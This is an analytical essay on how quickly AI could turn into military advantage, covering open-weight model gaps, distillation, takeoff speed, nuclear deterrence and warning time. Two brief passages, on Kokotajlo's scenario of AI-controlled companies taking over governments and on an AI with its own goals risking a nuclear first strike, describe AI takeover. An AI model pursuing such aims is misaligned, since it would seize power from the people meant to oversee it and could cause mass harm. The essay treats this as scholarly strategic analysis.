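*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download in November 2026, it matched the general ability of a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with about three in an October 2025 analysis.

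*How far behind are open models?* (2026) puts the gap at 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8–10 months on tests whose questions are private. Developers may have tuned their models for the public tests. If so, the private results are a better guide to the gap on an unfamiliar military problem.

Cyber skills have spread more slowly than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is 6–7 months. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, tested how well it could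 turn known flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Some of these gaps are shorter than the 3.6-month head start in the illustration and some are longer, so they don't show whether a leader could win before its rival caught up. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But the head start is counted from when the leader gets the AI. If the leader then takes a year to find a concept, test it and prepare its forces, a rival six months behind will have AI as good as the leader's original before the first attack.

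### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also narrow the gap through *distillation*, which trains one model to imitate another. The rival sends many questions to the stronger model, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's code or parameters.

Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that distillation is a major reason Chinese models have caught up. On one leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, the American lead fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. That fits the argument, but better Chinese research would produce the same trend.

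Elbaum's cost comparison also makes distillation look cheaper than it is. It compares the $600 cost of a 2023 Stanford project with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama, and treats Llama as the teacher. The Stanford team actually used Llama as the student, training the finished model on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 paid only for improving the behaviour of a model that Meta had already trained.

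Distillation would be less useful against an AI military planner on a classified network, because a rival couldn't send it questions. The rival could imitate the public model the planner is built on, but would still lack the planner's simulator and secret data. Elbaum accepts that a leading model is necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage, since armed forces must also integrate, test and deploy it.

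Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China's progress in AI. Distillation weakens these controls by reducing the computing power needed to train a model, but a rival still needs chips to run one. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, a rival would take ten times as long to search for plans. If the leader's search takes a day, the rival's ten days would hardly affect a window of several months, but if it takes a month, the rival would need ten months and the controls could decide who wins.

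Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon staff inside AI companies and giving the department exclusive use of some models before their public release. Three months of early access would add three months to the head start, provided the Pentagon could start using the model within that time.

### Why some weapons are hard to copy

Weapons are usually harder to copy than an AI model's answers. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter aircraft.

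Gilli and Gilli explain in War on the Rocks that much of the knowledge needed to copy military technology is tacit: engineers learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. A spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine doesn't get the factory's experience of making one. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), also by Gilli and Gilli, lists engines, stealth and aerospace software among China's weaknesses. In a fighter with one engine, even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable. China has since built stealth fighters in large numbers, so the gap has probably narrowed.

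The opposing view is that AI makes war depend more on software, which spreads easily. A downloaded model does spread easily, since every copy works equally well, but the software that controls a particular aircraft spreads less easily because engineers have to fit it to that aircraft's sensors and engines and test the result.

A rival could therefore copy new tactics for simple drones much faster than tactics that depend on advanced jets. The country with the most sophisticated industry wouldn't always have the advantage. Molloy reports that Ukrainian drone makers depend almost entirely on China for parts such as magnets, motors and processors. In a contest over cheap drones, China might copy an American concept faster than the United States could expand production.

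Gilli and Gilli's argument also barely addresses countermeasures. A country that can't build a stealth fighter might still attack the fighter's runway, hide the targets or use decoys. A weapon that is hard to copy gives a longer window of advantage only if the rival has no easier way to counter it.

### Whether antidotes arrived in time

Gray argues that every revolutionary change in warfare sets off a search for antidotes, which eventually triumph. Rivals may imitate, buy or steal the new method, or find tactics or political responses that reduce its value. Gray makes a strong case that no country keeps such an advantage for ever, but his claim would hold even if the innovator won before rivals found an antidote.

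| New way of fighting | Time to a decisive result | Time to an effective answer |
|---|---|---|
| German infiltration tactics, March 1918 | Never reached | About 4 months |
| German armoured attack on France, May 1940 | 6 weeks | Too late for France |
| German armoured attack on the Soviet Union, June 1941 | Never reached | About 5½ months to the first major counter-offensive |
| American atomic bombs, August 1945 | 9 days to Japan's surrender | 4 years to the first Soviet test |

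The dates simplify what happened. For instance, the Soviet declaration of war also contributed to Japan's surrender, and the Soviet army took much longer than five and a half months to master armoured warfare.

In early June 1940, French troops partly countered the German tank attacks by turning villages and woods into strongpoints that could fight on after the tanks had passed them. This slowed the attack for several days, but the Allies had already lost their best armies in the north, and too few divisions remained to hold the line.

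The Soviet Union suffered even larger losses and survived them. Gray reports that when the invasion began, German intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 240 divisions or their equivalents, but it actually had about 281. By February 1943 it had 581. It also had far more territory to give up, so it could keep fighting until it learned how to stop the Germans.

Gray observes that new methods have worked best against poorly prepared enemies, citing Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. The insurgency that followed came too late to save the Iraqi government, but by Gray's standard it counts as a political antidote.

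With AI, the French army might have worked out its strongpoint tactics within days, rather than weeks, of the first attack. France would still have needed to send out orders and move its divisions into position while German tanks were driving towards the Channel. A rival with large reserves, room to retreat and working factories would have more time to use what it learned from AI.

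## What faster exploitation would mean for takeoff speed and decisive advantage

Debates about the speed of AI takeoff are usually about how quickly AI would improve. A rival government would care more about how soon those improvements would let the leading country defeat it. *Capability takeoff* is the rise in what AI systems can do, and *impact takeoff* is the rise in their effect on the world, including on who would win a war. The exploitation lag is one of the main reasons the two can happen at different times and speeds.

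### How a shorter lag speeds up impact

If an armed force always fights with AI that is ten years behind the newest, its impact takeoff follows the same path as the capability takeoff, ten years later. If the force instead shortens its lag from ten years to two between 2030 and 2034, it goes from using the AI of 2020 to using the AI of 2032. It absorbs 12 years of progress in four, so impact grows three times as fast as capability even though AI research has not sped up.

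In general, if the lag shrinks by r years every year, impact advances 1 + r times as fast as capability. In the example, r is 2. The burst ends when the lag can shrink no further, and after that impact can only keep pace with capability.

A long lag therefore lets unused capability build up. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, one participant described a similar build-up called *hardware overhang*. When someone invents a new AI technique, the world may already have many times more computers than the technique needs.

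An armed force's existing drones and missiles could serve the same role as those spare computers, because a new way of using them that needed only new software might release much of their unused capability within weeks.

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that if the importance of different resources changed abruptly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% of the resources that mattered. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw the change coming. He also thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment.

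### How fast capability is growing

The most detailed recent evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

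Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of a common index of AI test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The acceleration is clear only when models that Anthropic has not released are included, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

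METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

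Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Better software and more computing power both improve AI. If only software progress has sped up, it must be going perhaps two to three times as fast to roughly double the overall pace.
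2. Software progress itself depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress rises with its square root. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times as much.

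Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's rough estimate. If both are right, making researchers ten times faster has only about doubled the pace of progress, because the supply of computing power did not grow faster too. Military innovation is limited in the same way when AI speeds up the search for concepts but not the later stages. The speed-up in research could still reinforce itself, and Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

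METR's estimate is weak evidence about military effect. It covers tasks with clear answers, which campaign plans don't have, and METR is unsure how closely performance on those tasks tracks broader real-world ability. METR also studied how one company does research, which is not evidence of how quickly an army tests a concept, changes its doctrine or trains its soldiers. The Pentagon has even been removing that company's models from its networks.

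Faster AI progress would probably leave more capability unused at first. Suppose a force takes three years to bring a new AI system into service. If AI starts improving twice as fast, the force will be behind by what used to be six years of progress, instead of three.

### Whether a short lead could be enough

In 2019 Kokotajlo, who later compared AI takeover with the Spanish conquests, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster:

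1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years would probably have been enough to defeat the rest of the world.
2. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks in proportion, to between 3 years and 0.3 years.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and one that kept its discoveries secret might stay ahead for a few years.

Kokotajlo's example for the first step was that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. A reader objected that German tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed. So even with a 30-year lead, the outcome could depend on whether the leader won before its supplies ran out.

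In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the third step. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

Suppose every project discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead, so it has 300 ideas its rivals lack. If everyone then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, a rival can find those 300 in 0.3 years. According to Kokotajlo's second step, the leader would need a three-year lead at the new pace, or 3,000 ideas, which is ten times what it has.

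The leader's stock of secret ideas would also grow, but probably not by enough. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each project makes all its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks a lot.

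For example, the leader might gain 900 public ideas and 100 of its own each year, while the rival gains the same 900 and 90 of its own. After three years, the leader's advantage would have grown from 300 ideas to 330, but the rival could now gain that many in four months.

This correction matters less for a project that itself produces a large share of all progress. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. This is his judgement, and the 30% threshold does not come from his model.

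Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. In the 2014 discussion, he pointed out that a company with a billion-dollar budget could multiply its output by a thousand and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Governments might also seize its assets.

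Kokotajlo replies that a company might take over a government instead of fighting it, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI. He usually imagines that AI systems would already control the company. Taking over a government would avoid most of the work of fielding an army, because the government would already have one. But officers and officials would have to obey the new leaders, and they might refuse if they understood what had happened.

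### What the exploitation lag adds

A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether the ability to win might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, which Kokotajlo thought might be a better model. Both seem to matter, because the lead in ideas affects how large the advantage is and the lead in time affects whether the leader can use it before its rivals catch up.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 years ahead and needs five years to turn a new AI capability into forces that can use it. A rival that also needs five years will be ready 0.3 years after the leader, which could be long enough to matter. But the rival would catch up if it did the work just 6% faster, perhaps by watching the leader's exercises and avoiding its mistakes.

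| Lead in AI | Time the leader needs to exploit it | Cut in that time that lets the rival draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 years | 60% |
| 0.3 years | 5 years | 6% |
| 0.3 years | 6 months | 60% |

In the second row, faster research shrinks the lead to a tenth of its original length, which makes it much easier to cancel out and removes most of its military value. In the third row, exploitation is also ten times faster, so the shorter lead is as hard to cancel out as the original. The prospects for a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff therefore depend heavily on whether exploitation speeds up as much as research does.

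However, faster exploitation does not make the leader's 300 ideas more powerful. They might add little beyond what a well-prepared enemy can already counter. The leader would still have to win before its rival copied or countered whatever it fielded.

According to another comment on Kokotajlo's review, ideas turn into capability unusually easily in software, but a strategic threat must eventually take a form other than software. Short leads should therefore matter most in cyber operations and drone tactics, where the lag is probably shortest.

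### Wonder weapons

A single new weapon might avoid this problem if the leader could use it almost immediately. Mitre (2025), a vice president at RAND, called this a "wonder weapon" in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. ("Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Mitre imagined an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model might find and exploit enough weaknesses in an enemy's networks to make a decisive first cyber strike possible.

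Mitre lists a broader shift in military power, caused by armed forces adopting AGI on a large scale, as a separate problem from the wonder weapon. Such adoption could change the balance between hiding and finding, for example. A cyber weapon could be ready soon after the model that designed it, but large-scale adoption would take longer because it would have to go through budgets, training and factories. A government preparing only for the wonder weapon might miss the slower change, which seems the more likely of the two given how long armed forces have taken to adopt AI so far.

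Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* collects several objections to the idea of a wonder weapon. Building one may take experiments, energy and other resources that intelligence cannot replace. Fitting it into existing forces may be hard, and it may not work the first time anyone uses it.

Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A country can show its rivals a public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, and threaten them with it. A covert capability works only while rivals don't know about it, so its owner can benefit only by using it. An AI-made cyberattack would probably be covert, because a rival that saw a demonstration could start fixing the flaw it exploits. In that case, the owner couldn't test it on the real target before the main attack.

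The atomic bomb came closest to being a wonder weapon, but the United States did not use its early monopoly to dominate the world. Some senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people such a war would kill.

Participants in the 2014 discussion disagreed about whether an attack just after the Second World War would have worked. One thought the United States could have gained world domination by using its few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled a country that had survived the losses of 1941–42. A country can therefore have a short exploitation lag for a single attack and still lack enough weapons to win the war.

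### Sabotage or resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to shorten the lag much more broadly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe superintelligence as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation" and compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

They distinguish two levels of advantage. *Subnuclear dominance* would let a state subdue its enemies without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A *strategic monopoly* would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. This might come from a sensor network that revealed every nuclear submarine or a missile defence that no retaliation could get through.

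Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce such a monopoly, by methods ranging from secret cyberattacks on a model's training to bombing a data centre. They call this stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. As examples of people considering such attacks, they cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

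The exploitation lag affects how soon a rival would feel it had to act. If the leader needed years to turn superintelligence into usable forces, the rival could wait to see whether anything dangerous came of it. If the leader needed only weeks, the rival might decide to attack the data centres before anyone knew whether the AI had military value. A rival could therefore start a war because it believed exploitation would be very fast, even if that belief were wrong.

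*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), instead proposes making a surprise attack less rewarding. It argues that an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter fast-changing enemy weapons, without slowing AI down or trying to win the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack.

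Resilience is useful even if nobody knows which new weapon to expect. Spare power supplies and data centres in several places would lengthen the time an attacker needed to win, whether it used malware or missiles. They would help much less against an attacker that could disarm the defender's nuclear forces.

### Why nuclear weapons are hard to defeat

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI would not let one major nuclear power completely dominate another as long as both kept this capability. They note that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited power to coerce Russia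 over matters Russia considers vital.

An attacker could try to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that would carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Submarines make the first approach especially hard because they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

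AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But the ocean is noisy, covering even part of it would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and the defender would respond, for example by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

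The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything, because one surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 separate targets, including submarines, missile trucks and silos, and has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, it will destroy all 200 with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, its chance of missing each target could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. Showing with 95% confidence that its methods were that reliable would take about 60,000 realistic trials without a failure.

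Nobody could run those trials. A navy can practise finding its own submarines, but the enemy's will behave differently, and a real attempt to destroy one would start the war. The failures also might not be independent, since if the attacker is wrong about how the enemy hides its missile trucks, dozens could survive. AI could greatly speed up the search for an attack plan, but the attacker would still lack the evidence those trials would provide.

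Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The Cold War gives some reason to expect a president to be cautious. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But this tracking did not reveal where every weapon was, and the United States did not attempt a disarming strike.

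This argument is weaker if AI improves very quickly. Most countermeasures take time to build, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could undermine mutual assured destruction. A successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers in hours, leaving the victim no time to adapt. The exploitation lag before the strike could still be long, since the attacker might first have to build and place thousands of sensors.

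Deterrence also depends on how much risk the attacker will accept. One participant in the 2014 discussion thought the United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI pursuing its own goals might accept it. Such an AI would need much less evidence than a president would before attacking, so it might launch a first strike even though it couldn't test one beforehand.

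## How much warning others would have

*Warning time* is the time between the first sign outsiders can observe and the decisive use of a capability. Armed forces have often unintentionally given their rivals years of warning, because officers argued about new ideas in print and tested them in the open. Most of that activity was part of the search and validation stages. If AI moves those stages onto private computers, the exploitation lag could become harder to observe as well as shorter.

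### What intelligence services watch for

The strategist Thomas Mahnken has listed signs that a rival is changing how it fights. *Chinese Anti Ship Ballistic Missile Development* (Erickson, 2013) applies the list to the DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers. The table sorts Mahnken's signs by stage and adds procurement and deployments.

| Stage | Signs to watch for | What outsiders saw of the DF-21D |
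|---|---|---|
| Search | Professional articles, speeches, groups studying recent wars | A 2004 article for China's missile force on disabling carriers |
| Validation | Wargames, test ranges, experimental units, trial exercises | A test and training unit, formed as early as 2006 |
| Adoption | New units, doctrine, career paths, promotions and staff-college courses | The unit's apparent conversion to an operational brigade, as early as 2009 |
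| Fielding | Factories, purchases, large exercises, deployments | A rocket-motor factory, finished by August 2009 |

The factory came to light by accident, when a city's environmental office published a list of building projects it had inspected.

From these signs, American analysts correctly identified the missile as a future threat, but they misjudged the timing. US naval intelligence publicly named the threat in 2004, six years before the American commander in the Pacific said that China could use the missile. *Indigenous Weapons Development in China's Military Modernization* (Chang and Dotson 2012), a staff report for a US congressional commission, finds that the United States underestimated how fast China was developing it. The United States also underestimated the pace of China's J-20 stealth fighter, which flew in January 2011, when analysts had expected prototype tests to begin in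 2012.

Outside analysts seem to have missed the Yuan-class submarine altogether. In July 2004 a photograph of a finished boat appeared on the Chinese internet. A year earlier, the Pentagon had forecast that China's attack submarine fleet would consist of three other classes. Chang and Dotson, who used only public documents, attribute some of the errors to Chinese secrecy and others to neglect of Chinese technical journals that anyone could have read. Analysts with secret information may have known more. The submarine probably did not enter service until 2006, so outsiders still had about two years' notice.

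Analysts can watch a rival closely and still misjudge it. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest 2003) reviews Mahnken's study of American intelligence in that period. Well-connected attachés learned some of Germany's most closely held secrets, and their reports helped shape American tank forces. In Japan, secrecy and American preconceptions hid much more. Pyke (2017) notes that the United States devoted most of its intelligence effort to Japan, yet failed to appreciate the threat from Japanese air power in 1941.

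### Which signs would disappear

An AI system can generate and compare operational concepts without anyone publishing an article or holding a conference. The computing might also be hard to notice. At the speed the US Air Force wants from WarMatrix, one copy of a simulation could play a 30-day campaign about 10,000 times in a month, and a thousand copies could play it 10 million times. If each copy ran on a machine drawing one kilowatt, together they would draw one megawatt, a small fraction of what a large data centre uses. Simulations that used language models as commanders would need more power.

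Many signs of adoption could disappear too. A force that changes its drones' tactics through a software update may not need new units, bases or career paths. It could use the old tactics in every public exercise and load the new ones just before a war.

Signs that depend on physical activity would mostly remain:

- *Factories and munitions stocks*: outsiders can often see a factory expand, though they may have to guess how many missiles are in storage.
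- *New units*: Passey (2024) reports that China's missile force grew from 22 launch brigades to 41 after 2005.
- *Launches*: the Pentagon publicly confirmed Chinese missile tests in the South China Sea in August 2020, according to a report collected by Erickson, in *The China Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile (ASBM) Bookshelf*.
- *Data centres*: satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supplies, but a building that runs chatbots looks much like one that runs war plans.
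- *Field tests*: a rival can watch drones fly, though it may not learn what their software is meant to do.

The less accurately a simulator matches reality, the more ideas a force has to test outdoors, where rivals might see them. A better simulator would therefore shorten validation and give rivals less warning.

### Warning of a capability, a concept and an attack

Outsiders may learn that a capability exists, that its owner has worked out how to use it, or that an attack is coming. These warnings can arrive years apart. The table compares helicopter air assault, as a rival might have watched it develop, with an invented case in which AI finds a new tactic for an existing drone fleet.

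| Warning that | Helicopter air assault, before Ia Drang in 1965 | Drone tactic found by AI (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 15 years, from the Korean War | 3 years, from the first drone deliveries |
| A concept exists | 11 years, from Gavin's article in *Harper's* | None, if outsiders can't see the software update |
| An attack is coming | 3½ months, from President Johnson's public order sending the division | 2 weeks, from movements of fuel and ammunition |

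In this example, AI shortens the warning of how an attacker plans to fight more than the warning of a military buildup, because factories still have to produce drones and supplies still have to move. Defenders need to know how the attacker plans to fight so they can prepare for it. In May 1940, France expected a German attack, but not its main route or its speed.

In cyber operations, even the warning of an attack could nearly disappear. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Army exercise, set in 2027, in which an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers built this speed into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that such attacks are possible. But it led the Army's principal cyber adviser to ask whether people should be less involved in defensive decisions in war than in peacetime.

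### When science moves faster than defence planning

Warning is useful only if it comes early enough to respond, and some defences take decades to replace. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. A century's worth of progress would then take ten years, so by 2040 the technology would reach the level planners had expected in 2130.

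The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Pruet and colleagues calculate that before the last one first deploys, sensing would be fifty years ahead of the level expected when that submarine retires. Their calculation implies that it would retire around 2080.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. If the pace of progress only doubled, sensing in 2040 would be at the level expected in 2050, well within the submarines' planned life. Reaching the 2080 level by 2040 would take a fivefold speed-up. Pruet and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not a forecast.

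Even with faster research, a rival would also have to make and lay the sensors, which would probably give some warning. But the first Columbia-class submarine is due to take 11 years to build, from 2020 to 2031. If the United States noticed the sensors three years before the network worked, it wouldn't have time to design and build a replacement, though it might have time for cheaper countermeasures.

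Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, make the argument more generally. They describe defence planning as relying on two clocks that used to keep time with each other, one for building weapons and the other for scientific progress. AI speeds up only the second. (Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for the idea.)

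Predicting the shapes of proteins is a strong example of AI speeding up research. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would not have matched the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. In materials science, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. Nobody has yet made most of these compounds in a laboratory, so their stability is only predicted.

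These examples show that a forecast based on past progress can be wrong by decades. But they are famous successes, chosen in hindsight, from fields with plenty of data or an easy way to check answers. They are weaker evidence about sensors that have to work in a noisy ocean, and weaker still about campaign plans.

### Whether officials could judge a rival's lead

Officials would also have to interpret any warning they received. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants acted as advisers to the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government help, saying it had already crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI.

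The participants had to judge whether both technical claims were believable. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Their own views on that question strongly affected their advice, and those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Their sense of how much time they had depended partly on what they took "AGI" to mean.

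The scenario had no correct answer, so the exercise couldn't measure how accurately officials judge a rival's lead. But it does show how people who overestimated the lead might recommend steps that made a crisis worse. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations in this series, and comparing them could show whether the pattern holds.

The participants also began with a clear report of what China intended. Real officials might have only a new data centre and conflicting expert opinions to go on. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

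### How AI could improve warning

AI could help analysts as well as the people they watch. It can examine far more foreign journals, purchase notices and satellite images than a human staff can, and this might have corrected some of the errors that Chang and Dotson found. It would help less if a rival stopped publishing.

Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI might also work out secrets that nobody has leaked. It might infer what leaders discussed in private from their other behaviour, or rediscover a technical secret from the laws of physics and mathematics. People have rediscovered technical secrets without AI. British government cryptographers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers invented it independently and published it.

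A defender could run its own search to find out what a rival might have found. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests this might work, because AI models at two companies independently found similar methods at about the same time. But a rival's military planner might have a different simulator and secret data about the rival's own forces, so its results could differ more from the defender's.

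AI can also imitate a rival's decision-makers. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of Congress played the American side in a Taiwan crisis against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Such an agent might help officials anticipate a familiar kind of attack. But it could be least reliable about a new military concept, because its training material describes what China has already done or written.

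Better detection may also produce too many false alarms. Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000 changes in a rival's forces, of which only one is a dangerous new concept. If it catches 95% of dangerous changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 11 alarms on average. About ten of those will be false, but people would have to investigate them all.

### Proposed remedies

Incident reporting rules would require AI developers, and perhaps armed forces, to tell others when a system did something dangerous or unexpected. If a model broke into another company's network, for example, the report would reveal something about its hacking ability. But a secret planning system that worked as intended would produce no incidents to report, and governments would probably exempt military systems.

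Outside evaluation of internal models would help give warning because a company's strongest model may be one it hasn't released. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this work, though Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence. A foreign military is unlikely to give outsiders even that much access. Tests of general ability would also only give warning of a capability, without showing whether anyone had worked out how to use it militarily.

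Under *agreed transparency*, rival governments would exchange information. Generous and colleagues recommend confidence-building measures on the capabilities and deployment of military AI, and say governments should explore treaties, though they accept that such measures are imperfect. A possible model is the Vienna Document, an agreement among European, North American and Central Asian states that requires 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. Western governments have accused Russia of avoiding such limits by dividing large exercises into smaller ones. A similar rule could cover large drone exercises, but not anything tested only in simulation.

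Governments could also exchange figures on computing power. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output a country can produce at a given quality, and how long it would take to turn civilian computers over to national use in an emergency. If a government could take over commercial data centres within days, their civilian use in peacetime would do little to reassure other countries. But neither figure would show what a military AI had discovered. Inspectors could find that out only by looking at what the computers were running, and a government would resist because a rival that learned of a new concept could start preparing a counter. Pruet and colleagues warn that revealing a weakness in a country's defences could also tempt someone to attack.

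A government can run its own AI search for military concepts without a rival's consent. Generous and colleagues recommend that the United States run such searches on a large scale, because no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for a code-breaking problem would cost a few hundred dollars. Military concepts would cost much more to check, and finding one would not show that a rival had found it too. The search would also create a collection of attack plans that a rival could steal.
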